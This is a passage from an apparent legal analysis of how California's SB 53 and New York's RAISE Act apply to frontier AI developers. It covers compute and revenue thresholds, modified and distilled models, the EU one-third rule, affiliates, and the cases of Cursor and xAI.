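As a compromise, Curl proposes counting a model's cumulative compute but restricting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This definition would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl suggests that California's Department of Technology could make this change, but under SB 53 the department only recommends changes to the definitions, and the legislature would have to enact them.

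The original developer may also be responsible for what others do to its model. Out of Control raised the concern that a developer would have to publish a new transparency report whenever someone else substantially modified its open-weight model, and asked for a sentence ruling this out. The enacted text has no such sentence, but it ties the report to "deploying" a model, which most naturally means the developer's own release. The duty to report incidents is less clear. It covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and a copy modified by someone else may or may not still be one of the developer's models.

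### Distillation

In distillation, a company trains a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, without needing the stronger model's parameters. The student has its own parameters and its own original training run, so even under the cumulative reading, the stronger model would be hard to treat as a "preceding foundation model" that the company modified. If the student began as an open-weight model, the open-weight model's compute would count under the cumulative reading, but the stronger model's compute probably would not.

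New York's original act covered distillation directly. Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), written before the act was amended, describes two ways a model could qualify as a frontier model. The first was a joint test of compute and cost. The second applied if a developer used a frontier model or its output to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities, at a compute cost above $5 million. The March 2026 amendment removed the distillation route along with the rest of the old definition.

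Despite its $5 million figure, the dropped clause mattered only for companies that had already spent heavily. Duties fell only on "large developers", those whose spending totalled $100 million, so a start-up that spent $6 million on a single distilled model would have had no duties.

For those companies, the amendment removes two duties for smaller distilled models. A laboratory might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and distill it into a cheaper product with 2 × 10^25. It would still be a frontier developer because of the larger model, but the cheaper product would no longer be a frontier model. The laboratory could release that product without a transparency report and would not have to report incidents that involve it alone. California's law encourages incident reports about models below the threshold but doesn't require them.

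The amendment also exempts a rival that distills the laboratory's model, however much it spends, provided that it never performs 10^26 operations on any one model of its own. Under the original text, such a rival could have become a large developer once its spending on distilled models passed $100 million.

Curl fears that developers could bypass SB 53 by training a large model and distilling it into a small one with frontier capabilities. The law would still cover such a developer because of the large model, so the gap matters more when a company distills another developer's model. Curl suggests that California may need to count the stronger model's compute too, but concedes that this would make the distinction between models less clear and face the same lack of compute figures as with open-weight models.

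### The European one-third rule

The two state laws do not settle when a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a regulated developer itself, but the European Commission has addressed this question under the EU AI Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, treat the company as a "provider", the Act's term for a regulated developer, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the copy that PPC Land published, the Commission calls this threshold an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

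If the modifier can't know or estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations if the EU classes the base model as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 otherwise. A modifier that becomes a provider generally has to document only its own changes and new training data. If the base model posed systemic risk, though, the modifier takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

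The rule applies only to developers other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it uses. When customers fine-tune a model through the provider's own servers, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters. Neither state act specifies who "trains" a model in that case.

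The following table shows whether the second firm becomes a regulated developer under the European criterion and under each of the two readings of the state laws.

| Base model | Second firm adds | Cumulative reading | Person-specific reading | EU criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
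| 2 × 10^26 | 10^21 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No |

Adding 3 × 10^25 operations meets the European one-third threshold on the smaller base model but not on the larger one. The Commission justifies a relative threshold by saying that the same modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters. It also accepts that few modifications may currently reach the threshold, and says that its approach may change.

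The guidelines are not binding law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. It also states that the Commission enforces model providers' duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026. Neither the Act nor the guidelines bind courts in California or New York, but they show how legislators could write a rule for those who modify models.

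### Cursor's Composer models

SpaceX has bought the coding tool Cursor and renamed it Grok Build (Smith, 2026, *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*). In 2025, Curl named Cursor among the companies that could escape SB 53 by fine-tuning open-weight models if the cumulative reading is wrong. Cursor's models are an example of how large a share of the training a second firm can do.

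When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not disclose that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The origin came out after Kimi employees examined the model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot then confirmed the origin and described Cursor's access as part of an "authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor's own *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) now names Kimi K2.5 as the base, with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Cursor trained it further on a large amount of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

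Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives no total for training compute, but the total can be roughly estimated. The report describes training on about 15 trillion tokens on top of an earlier model, Kimi K2, which was itself trained on 15.5 trillion tokens according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). With 32 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives about 3 × 10^24 operations for each stage and 5.9 × 10^24 in total.

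Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 on the same base, Cursor's *Composer* page puts the company's own share at 85%. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that the remaining 15% is split evenly between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with the two models' nearly equal token counts.

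| Model | Base models' compute | Cursor's own compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 5.9 × 10^24 | about 1.8 × 10^25 | about 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5 | 5.9 × 10^24 | about 3.3 × 10^25 | about 3.9 × 10^25 |

On these figures, neither model made Cursor a frontier developer under either reading. But Composer 2.5 is below the threshold by a factor of only about 2.6, and the estimate could be too low. The Decoder reports Robinson's quarter as a share of pretraining alone. If that is right, Composer 2's reinforcement learning would add to the total. Cursor also trained partly in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, in which chips perform more operations per hour than in 16-bit arithmetic, so if its percentages measure chip time, they may understate its share of the operations. Fireworks AI also ran the model to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. The statutes probably count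 that work, but Cursor's percentages may not include it.

Cursor could also argue that Composer isn't a foundation model, because the technical report describes it as "specializing entirely on coding ability". That argument looks doubtful because Composer started as a general-purpose model, and besides writing code it answers questions, makes plans and searches the web.

The result would differ under the EU's AI Act. Cursor added about three times the base models' compute to make Composer 2, so it would count as the model's provider if it placed Composer 2 on the EU market. Cursor's share of the compute alone also appears to exceed 10^25 operations, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

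Cursor says that it is training a "significantly larger model from scratch" with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute. If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the new model would take roughly 4 × 10^26 operations, well over the threshold, and there would be no earlier developer's compute to subtract. SpaceXAI had already released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). When two companies train a model together, the person-specific reading leaves unclear how to divide the compute between them, unless they count as one person, as New York's definition allows.

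## The $500 million revenue line and the counting of affiliates

Whether a frontier developer is large depends on the gross revenues that it and its affiliates "collectively had" in the preceding calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026) use the same wording.

### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is a company's income before it subtracts any costs, so a developer can lose billions of dollars a year and still qualify as a large frontier developer. The acts don't limit the figure to income from AI or to sales in either state. A supermarket chain with $20 billion in sales would be a large frontier developer from the day it began training a frontier model, even if it never sold access to the model.

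Money from investors is not revenue. A start-up that raises $3 billion by selling shares, spends $200 million of it on a frontier training run and has no customers is a smaller frontier developer. But neither act defines "gross revenues", and interest on a large cash balance might count. At 4% interest, a start-up would need $12.5 billion in the bank to earn $500 million a year.

The missing definition also matters when a developer sells through another company. If a cloud platform charges a customer $100 for using the developer's model and keeps $20, the developer may record either $100 or $80 in revenue, depending on which company the accounting rules treat as the seller.

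Sales within a group raise a similar problem. Suppose a parent company has $350 million in outside sales and owns an AI laboratory whose only income is $200 million for services to the parent. Adding the two companies' separate revenues gives $550 million, but the group's consolidated accounts, which leave out internal sales, show $350 million. In *From Transparency to Oversight*, the law firm Kilpatrick calls California's test a "consolidated revenue threshold", which implies the lower figure. That seems the better reading, since the group took in only $350 million, but neither act uses the word "consolidated".

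### When a developer becomes large

A frontier developer with revenue of $450 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 remains a smaller frontier developer throughout 2026, even after its revenue for the year passes $500 million. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. If its revenue falls to $400 million in 2027, it stays large for the rest of that year and becomes a smaller frontier developer again on 1 January 2028.

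Neither act gives a newly large developer time to prepare. Such a developer must have a published framework from 1 January, probably before its accountants have finished the December figures. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so revenue in 2026 will determine whether a developer counts as large under both laws in 2027.

Both acts test revenue for the preceding calendar year, although the law firm Steptoe describes the period as the preceding fiscal year. A company whose fiscal year ends in June has to combine parts of two fiscal years to calculate its calendar-year revenue.

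Revenue announcements by young companies can also mislead, because they often give an annualized rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly sales rise steadily from $20 million in January to $60 million in December, it can announce a rate of $720 million a year. Its revenue for the calendar year is only $480 million, which is below the $500 million threshold for a large developer.

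The acts leave open how to treat a developer that is bought or sold. Suppose a group that earned $10 billion in 2025 buys a smaller frontier developer in June 2026. The developer probably becomes large on the day of the purchase, because it now has an affiliate that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. But it could argue that only companies that were already its affiliates in 2025 count, since the developer and its affiliates must have "collectively had" the revenue in that year. On that reading, the purchase would not make the developer large until January 2027 at the earliest. The same uncertainty arises when a group sells a developer.

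### Which companies are affiliates

Whether a company is an affiliate depends on control, either direct or through other companies, but neither act defines control. The phrase "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" is also used in securities regulation, where federal Rule 405 defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through voting shares, a contract or other means. California's Corporations Code has a similar definition. A court would probably start from these definitions, under which control depends on the facts rather than a fixed percentage of shares.

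A wholly owned subsidiary is an affiliate of its parent under any definition, and also of the parent's other subsidiaries, because the same company controls them all. A laboratory with no income is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent sells $2 billion of office equipment a year, even if the parent owns it through a holding company.

Two companies controlled by the same shareholder, including an individual, are also affiliates, even if they do no business together. If a founder holds 60% of the votes in both an AI laboratory and a car manufacturer, the car manufacturer's sales count towards the laboratory's $500 million threshold. If the founder holds 60% of the laboratory but only 15% of the car manufacturer, those sales count only if the founder runs the car manufacturer in practice, for example as a chief executive whom the other shareholders rarely oppose.

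Minority investors are harder to classify. An investor with 20% of the shares and one of seven board seats can object to a decision but can't direct the company, so it is probably not an affiliate. Vetoes over the budget, the choice of chief executive or the start of a training run would make that less certain. Other areas of law find control more readily than Rule 405 does. The federal Small Business Administration also adds up affiliates' revenue to decide whether a company is small, and it treats the power to block decisions as a form of control. New York's Insurance Law presumes control at 10% of the votes, though a company can rebut the presumption. That law doesn't govern the RAISE Act, but the Department of Financial Services administers both, so its staff will know the rule.

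Steptoe writes that affiliates could include "major investors" but does not explain when. An investor that controls the developer does count as an affiliate. If every investor with a large stake also counted, many well-funded start-ups would be large frontier developers because of the revenue of the technology companies that back them. That would be hard to reconcile with California's stated aim of sparing smaller companies.

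Kilpatrick's phrase suggests a narrower group, since consolidated accounts normally include only the subsidiaries that a parent controls. But it wrongly leaves out the founder's two companies, which are under common control even though an individual doesn't publish consolidated accounts.

New York will collect some of the relevant ownership information. Under section 1428 of the New York State Legislature's amending bill, a privately held large frontier developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. These thresholds govern disclosure and don't define control. The requirement also applies only to developers that already count as large, so DIGIT cannot use the lists to find a start-up that should count as large because of its investor's revenue.

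A cloud partner is usually not an affiliate. A developer may depend on one company for all its chips, but being able to cut off that supply does not mean the company directs the developer's management. New York's Insurance Law excludes ordinary commercial contracts for goods and non-management services from its definition of control. A cloud company could be an affiliate if its contract let it decide which models the developer trained, or if it also held enough shares to choose most of the board.

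### Splitting training between companies

The acts don't add up affiliates' compute, so a group might split a training run between subsidiaries. For example, one subsidiary could train a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and a sister company could then apply another 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. The finished model would have taken 1.3 × 10^26 operations, but neither subsidiary would have used more than 10^26.

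The sister company is still a frontier developer under the cumulative reading, so splitting the work can help the group only under the person-specific reading.

Even then, the plan would probably fail in New York, where the definition of "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert". Two subsidiaries that carry out their parent's training plan fit those words well, so they would count as one person that used 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The definition was already in the 2025 version of the act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), so legislators may not have had this maneuver in mind, but the wording still applies.

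SB 53 does not define "person", so California's attorney general would need another argument. The most direct is that the parent itself trained the model. If the parent planned both stages, paid for the chips and told each subsidiary what to do, it is natural to say that it used all the computing power. The act also requires courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, and California courts can disregard the separation between related companies when their owners abuse it. None of this is as clear as New York's definition, and a group whose subsidiaries really make their own decisions would have a reasonable defense.

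Splitting would bring little benefit in any case. A group whose model reaches New York would probably still have to publish a framework there, so splitting would mainly spare it California's whistleblower rules and the risk of California's penalties. But the group would have to run two training teams at arm's length.

It is easier for a large company to let an independent start-up do the training. Out of Control, which opposed SB 53, warned that revenue thresholds can favor large buyers that outsource regulated work to smaller, exempt companies. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a frontier model and license it to a bank. The start-up would be a smaller frontier developer, and the bank would not be a developer. However, license fees are revenue, so a start-up that collects more than $500 million in a year becomes a large frontier developer the following January. A bank that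 closely directs the training might also control the start-up, or count as one person with it in New York.

The bank could also buy the finished model outright. Under New York's 2025 text, a buyer that acquired full rights in a frontier model replaced the seller as the "large developer" if the seller kept no rights. The 2026 amendment dropped this rule, and SB 53 has no equivalent. A company that buys a frontier model without buying the company that trained it therefore seems to have no developer duties unless it trains the model further.

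### How legislators chose the line

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone, with no revenue test. One of its findings stated that 10^26 operations captured "only highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars. On 7 July, Anthropic published a proposal for transparency rules, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*. It suggested that the cutoff for exempting smaller developers could be about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and development or capital investment.

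Nine days later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited Anthropic's proposal when it described an amendment adding the $100 million revenue test. The amendment left out the spending test and deleted the finding about highly resourced developers. It counted only the developer's own revenue, so a laboratory with no income could have fallen outside the bill even if its parent company was rich.

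The September amendments raised the line to $500 million and included affiliates' revenue in the total. The committee listed the higher figure among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, but did not explain in its analysis why the figure should be $500 million. Neither state's act adjusts the figure for inflation.

The same amendments removed the attorney general's power to redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027 and instead gave the Department of Technology the job of making recommendations. Even under the earlier version, the attorney general could not have brought less well-resourced developers under the law without new legislation. If the attorney general found that those developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required a report to the legislature with a proposal.

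New York's original threshold was $100 million in total spending on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under AGORA's copy of the 2025 act, a developer would have counted only the final training run of each model, priced at the average published rate for cloud computing in the United States when training began. A company that owned its chips would have used the same rate, whatever it had paid for them.

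The total added little to the rest of the definition, because any frontier model that wasn't distilled already had to cost more than $100 million by itself.

The cost test would also have become easier to avoid as computing prices fell. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. At $1.40 an hour, the run would cost $97 million, and the model would have fallen outside the act. Training in 8-bit arithmetic takes roughly half the time, so it would have reduced the cost to about $69 million even at $2 an hour.

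The change to a revenue test removed start-ups that spend heavily and earn little from the group of large developers, but it also added companies with high revenue whose training runs cost less than $100 million. Morrison Foerster describes the change as narrowing the group, which is true only of its effect on the start-ups.

Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a different test in a framework written mainly for the federal government. The test would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The table applies four tests to hypothetical companies that have each trained one model slightly above 10^26 operations.

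| Company | Revenue over $100m (California, July 2025 draft) | Group revenue over $500m (both acts now) | Training cost over $100m (New York, 2025 text) | AI revenue over $500m or AI R&D over $1bn (2026 proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology group: $50bn revenue, $3bn AI R&D, $140m training run | Large | Large | Large | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up: no revenue, $1.5bn AI R&D, $140m training run | Not large | Not large | Large | Covered |
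| Manufacturer: $20bn revenue, none from AI, $150m AI R&D, $80m training run | Large | Large | Not large | Not covered |
| Low-cost start-up: $150m revenue, $300m AI R&D, $80m training run | Large | Not large | Not large | Not covered |

The two acts now place the heavier duties on a manufacturer experimenting with a single model, but not on a start-up that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research. The 2026 proposal would instead place those duties on the start-up and not the manufacturer.

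### Whether low revenue should mean fewer duties

Out of Control made the main objection to the revenue threshold, which is that a model trained with 10^26 operations "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". If the law exists because such models may be dangerous, the developer's sales are irrelevant. The newsletter considers the risks small and thinks SB 53 costs more than it is worth for companies of any size, so it is criticizing the law's logic rather than calling for wider regulation.

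Three trade associations seeking changes to SB 53, including the California Chamber of Commerce, made a similar case in a letter that the committee reproduced. They asked legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and quoted the report of the expert group Newsom had convened. The experts had cautioned against general thresholds based on the developer because they could miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and cover huge companies from other industries that were only exploring AI.

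DeepSeek is a poor example of the revenue line's effect. Its V3 model took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the compute test would exclude DeepSeek even if the revenue line were zero. The experts' warning about companies in other industries also applies less to SB 53 than to a law based on revenue alone, because SB 53 would cover a retailer or a bank only if it trained a frontier model.

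A well-funded start-up is a better example. It may have the money and staff to train a model as capable as those of the leading laboratories, yet it doesn't have to publish a framework or summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk. Because it trains its first frontier model before that model can earn anything, its duties are lightest when it has the least experience with models of that size. Even after its revenue passes $500 million, the additional duties don't begin until the next calendar year.

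Out of Control also objected that companies may limit their growth to stay below a threshold, as some French firms do to stay under 50 employees. This seems unlikely to matter much here, because even if compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million line, and few companies would turn away customers to save it. The newsletter also raised the concern that the law discourages large companies outside the AI industry from training their own frontier models. It cited a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million, but conceded that nearly all would license a model from someone else.

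The usual argument for exempting small companies is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on them and so protect established competitors. *Out of Control* acknowledged this as the practical case for the exemption. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. It again praised the law for exempting them when the law was about to take effect.

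These arguments are weaker for the companies that the revenue line affects. Each has already trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so it matters little that small companies in general are unlikely to do so. A company that can pay $100 million or more for a training run can also afford to write down how it manages the risks. California's deleted finding made a similar point about compute, that the 10^26 line already excluded developers without large resources.

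The exemption makes more sense as a precaution against falling costs, even if it protects few companies today. If the price of 10^26 operations drops to $10 million, many more small companies will cross the compute line, and most of their models will probably be well behind the best. The revenue line would exempt them from the heavier duties without new legislation. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors would also remain exempt.

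Out of Control took the California Legislature's finding that smaller companies might later need regulation as a sign that the exemption was provisional, and advised companies to plan for it to shrink or disappear. The legislature also told the Department of Technology to recommend a definition of "large frontier developer" that applies to "well-resourced frontier developers", which gives the department a reason to propose a change. A start-up with $3 billion in the bank and no sales is well-resourced by ordinary standards, and a spending test like Anthropic's would cover it once it spent $1 billion a year on AI research.

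## xAI

xAI makes the Grok chatbot. It began in March 2023 as one of Elon Musk's companies, and since February 2026 it has belonged to another of them, the rocket and satellite company SpaceX. Among developers outside the leading laboratories, it is the clearest case for coverage by both SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so it meets the definition of a foundation model. xAI appears to train it from scratch. A data disclosure in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes an original training run followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and does not mention starting from another developer's model. The dispute over modified models therefore hardly matters here, and the remaining questions are how much compute xAI used and how much its group earned.

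### Training compute

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations, about 15 times its estimate for Grok 2. It bases these figures on training time, available hardware, and public statements by xAI and Musk.

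The list grades the Grok 3 estimate "high-precision", the best of its three grades. If that means the same as "confident" in Epoch AI's database, the true figure is probably within a factor of three of the estimate, or between about 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^27. That whole range would be above the 10^26 threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and in September 2026 it still listed this as the largest known training run. The estimate assumes 246 million hours of H100 chip time, which Epoch AI derived from Grok 3's training resources and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled them up. Epoch AI warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague" and that the uncertainty is significant. An error in the Grok 3 estimate would also carry over to the Grok 4 estimate.

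Even so, the estimate could be off by a fair amount without putting Grok 4 below the threshold. At the H100's peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second, 246 million chip-hours could supply at most 8.9 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's estimate implies that xAI achieved about 56% of that, which is towards the top of the usual range. At 20%, the bottom of the range, the total would still be about 1.8 × 10^26. At a more typical 40%, Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if Epoch AI had overstated the chip-hours by a factor of 3.5.

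xAI's own disclosures offer only a partial check. xAI gives "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens" as the size of its training datasets but no parameter counts, so outsiders can't use the formula based on model size. It does say that Grok 3 and Grok 4 both began training in about September 2024, which suggests that they may share an original run. If they do, that run counts towards Grok 4's total too.

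Epoch AI's summary gives no figure for later Grok models. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, described Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, as SpaceX's largest model. That probably refers to its number of parameters, which doesn't show how much compute its training used.

This gap affects whether xAI had to publish a transparency report when it released Grok 4.5, but not whether xAI is a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. Training Grok 3 and Grok 4 before SB 53 took effect doesn't exempt xAI, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no earliest date. xAI could object that this applies the law to past conduct, but the duties concern only what a developer does from 1 January 2026.

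The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research center, also wrote that the law's thresholds captured only three models, from companies "like OpenAI and xAI". That count may relate to an earlier draft, because the center's summary includes fines of up to $10 million and a power for the attorney general to change the definitions, neither of which is in the enacted law.

### Revenue

xAI bought the social network X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought their parent, X.AI Holdings, on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock market listing. SpaceX recast its earlier accounts as if the three businesses had always been together. It reports xAI and X as one AI segment, so there are public figures for the two combined but not for xAI alone.

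| Whose revenue | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|
| xAI without X | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| xAI with X (SpaceX's AI segment) | $3.2 billion | $10.1 billion from April to September |
| SpaceX group, including xAI and X | $18.7 billion | $27.1 billion from January to September |

The 2025 figures come from the listing documents, as reported by Via Satellite's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026). The business built around Starlink, the group's satellite internet service, brought in $11.4 billion that year, most of the group's revenue. The 2026 figures are sums of the quarterly results.

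SpaceX gave no separate revenue for Grok subscriptions or for xAI's sales to software developers, as the newsletter theinnovationattorney points out. The figures in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) don't show whether xAI would have passed $500 million in revenue without X. The article gives $465 million for "AI solutions and infrastructure revenue", including $365 million from X and Grok subscriptions, and another $116 million from advertising. It describes the $465 million as a total, but the $465 million and $116 million add up to $581 million, almost exactly the amount by which the segment's revenue grew between 2024 and 2025. They are therefore probably increases rather than annual totals, and even if they were totals, the subscription figure combines X with Grok.

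xAI had passed the revenue threshold by the middle of 2025, whether or not X's revenue from before the acquisition counts. The two companies had the same parent from March 2025, which makes them affiliates on any definition of control. Their combined revenue was $737 million in the second quarter of 2025, which began after xAI had bought X, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

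xAI was therefore already a large frontier developer on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect and a month before it joined SpaceX. This conclusion requires counting X, but not SpaceX, Tesla or any other company of Musk's.

On that date, SpaceX's revenue probably counted too. SpaceX describes both purchases as transactions "between entities under common control", which is almost the wording of the statutes' definition of an affiliate. SpaceX uses the phrase for accounting reasons, and it doesn't bind a court applying SB 53, but SpaceX would find it awkward to argue the opposite. Tesla is a harder case because a court would have to decide whether Musk's role as chief executive amounts to control, but xAI's status doesn't depend on the answer.

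Common control could matter more for Musk's smaller companies. SpaceX's filing mentions Neuralink, which develops brain implants, and The Boring Company, which digs tunnels. If Musk controls either company, SpaceX's revenue would make that company a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model.

xAI will also be a large developer in 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. The group's revenue was $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceX's IPO*, and $7.8 billion in the second. It reached $14.6 billion in the third, as reported by Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Any one of those quarters would have been enough.

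Much of the AI segment's recent growth comes from renting out computing capacity, including to Anthropic and Google. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributes $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in second-quarter revenue to cloud contracts. This rental income also counts towards the threshold, but without it the segment would still have earned almost $1 billion that quarter.

### What joining SpaceX changes

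The merger with SpaceX left xAI's classification unchanged but made it much more secure. In 2025, xAI needed X's advertising and subscription revenue to exceed the threshold, unless SpaceX counted as an affiliate. Now Starlink's revenue alone would keep xAI above the threshold, even if X and Grok earned nothing.

It is harder to tell which company in the group is the developer. xAI's later framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), identifies the company as "xAI LLC". A Reuters story carried by The Star, *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026), calls xAI a subsidiary of SpaceX. A subsidiary remains a separate legal person when its ownership changes. If xAI LLC trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, it is still the frontier developer, and SpaceX did not become one merely by buying it.

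SpaceX could still become a frontier developer through later models. If it employs the researchers, owns the chips and decides which models to train, it may have trained those models itself. There are signs that it has absorbed xAI's work. Engadget refers to "the division previously known as xAI", and SpaceX has renamed the segment "Super Intelligence", according to Gerut. Epoch AI lists the developer as SpaceXAI. But brands and accounting segments don't determine which legal entity trains the models. Employment contracts and internal agreements, which only the group has, would be better evidence.

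The distinction makes little difference for most duties, since either company would be large and the group could publish one framework. But it might matter to a whistleblower. An engineer who works on Grok but is employed by SpaceX might have to show that SpaceX is itself a frontier developer, or that xAI LLC was also the engineer's employer, to rely on SB 53's protections.

In New York, the company that trains the models would have to register. That would probably be xAI LLC, whose parent is SpaceX. If SpaceX trains later models itself, it would have to register too. Because SpaceX has been publicly traded since 12 June 2026, the registration has to list only owners of 50% or more. SpaceX would be listed, but it is less clear whether Musk would be. SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4% of its votes after it went public, but his share of the company is smaller because some of his shares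 carry ten votes each.

SpaceX agreed in the second quarter of 2026 to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, according to SiliconANGLE. The purchase brought a second model developer into the group. Anysphere's Composer models appear to have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the purchase probably didn't add another frontier developer immediately. But if Anysphere trains a frontier model in its own name, it will be a large frontier developer from the first day of training. If it trains one jointly with xAI, the group will be covered through xAI however the two divide the work.

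SpaceX also works with Tesla on several projects, including one called Macrohard. SpaceX says the two companies have not settled the financial terms or who owns the intellectual property. If they trained a frontier model together on such a project, Tesla could itself become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish its own framework, whether or not Musk controls it.

### What xAI has said about coverage

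xAI dated its framework 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. In it, xAI states that the document "complies with" the California act and quotes the act's definition of catastrophic risk. It does not call itself a frontier developer or a large frontier developer, and it gives no figure for compute or revenue.

Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, so the timing and the reference to the act suggest that xAI placed itself in that class. xAI also addresses two subjects that SB 53 regulates only for large developers, which supports the same conclusion. The company says that employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, and that it reviews catastrophic risks before using a model widely inside the company.

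The document is also indirect evidence that xAI had passed 10^26 operations. With X's revenue included, xAI was well above $500 million, so it had to publish a framework only if it had also passed that compute threshold. xAI has the chip records and knows whether it had. A company that was sure it had stayed below the threshold would have had little reason to declare compliance with the act two days before it took effect. Still, a cautious company might do so without being sure, and declaring compliance does not bring a developer under the law. An attorney general who had to prove coverage in court would also want the training records.

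The same document ends with a data disclosure that xAI published under AB 2013, a separate California law about training data. The disclosure gives the dates on which xAI began training its models. AB 2013 has no threshold of 10^26 operations, so the disclosure doesn't show whether SB 53 applies.

The framework that took effect on 30 June 2026 refers to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models but not to California's act or New York's. xAI may have rewritten it with European requirements in mind. SB 53 doesn't require a framework to cite the act, and xAI promises to report incidents to the authorities when "applicable laws and regulations" require it. The omission therefore isn't evidence that xAI now considers itself exempt.

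SpaceX's May 2026 filing to sell shares to the public listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the regulatory risks facing xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). The filing is the only one of these documents in which the group connects xAI with the New York law. Companies list risks broadly in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so it shows that SpaceX thought the laws might affect xAI but doesn't concede that they do.

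A model card for Grok 4.5 would be even weaker evidence, because AI developers were publishing model cards years before the act existed. It would help show whether xAI is covered only if xAI described it as a report under SB 53 or disclosed the model's training compute.

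## Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon each take in more than $500 million on an average day, so either would become a large frontier developer as soon as it began training a frontier model. Microsoft's published figures suggest that it had not crossed the 10^26-operation threshold by October 2026, but that its next models might. Amazon has published much less about its models, so its status is harder to judge.

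### MAI-Thinking-1

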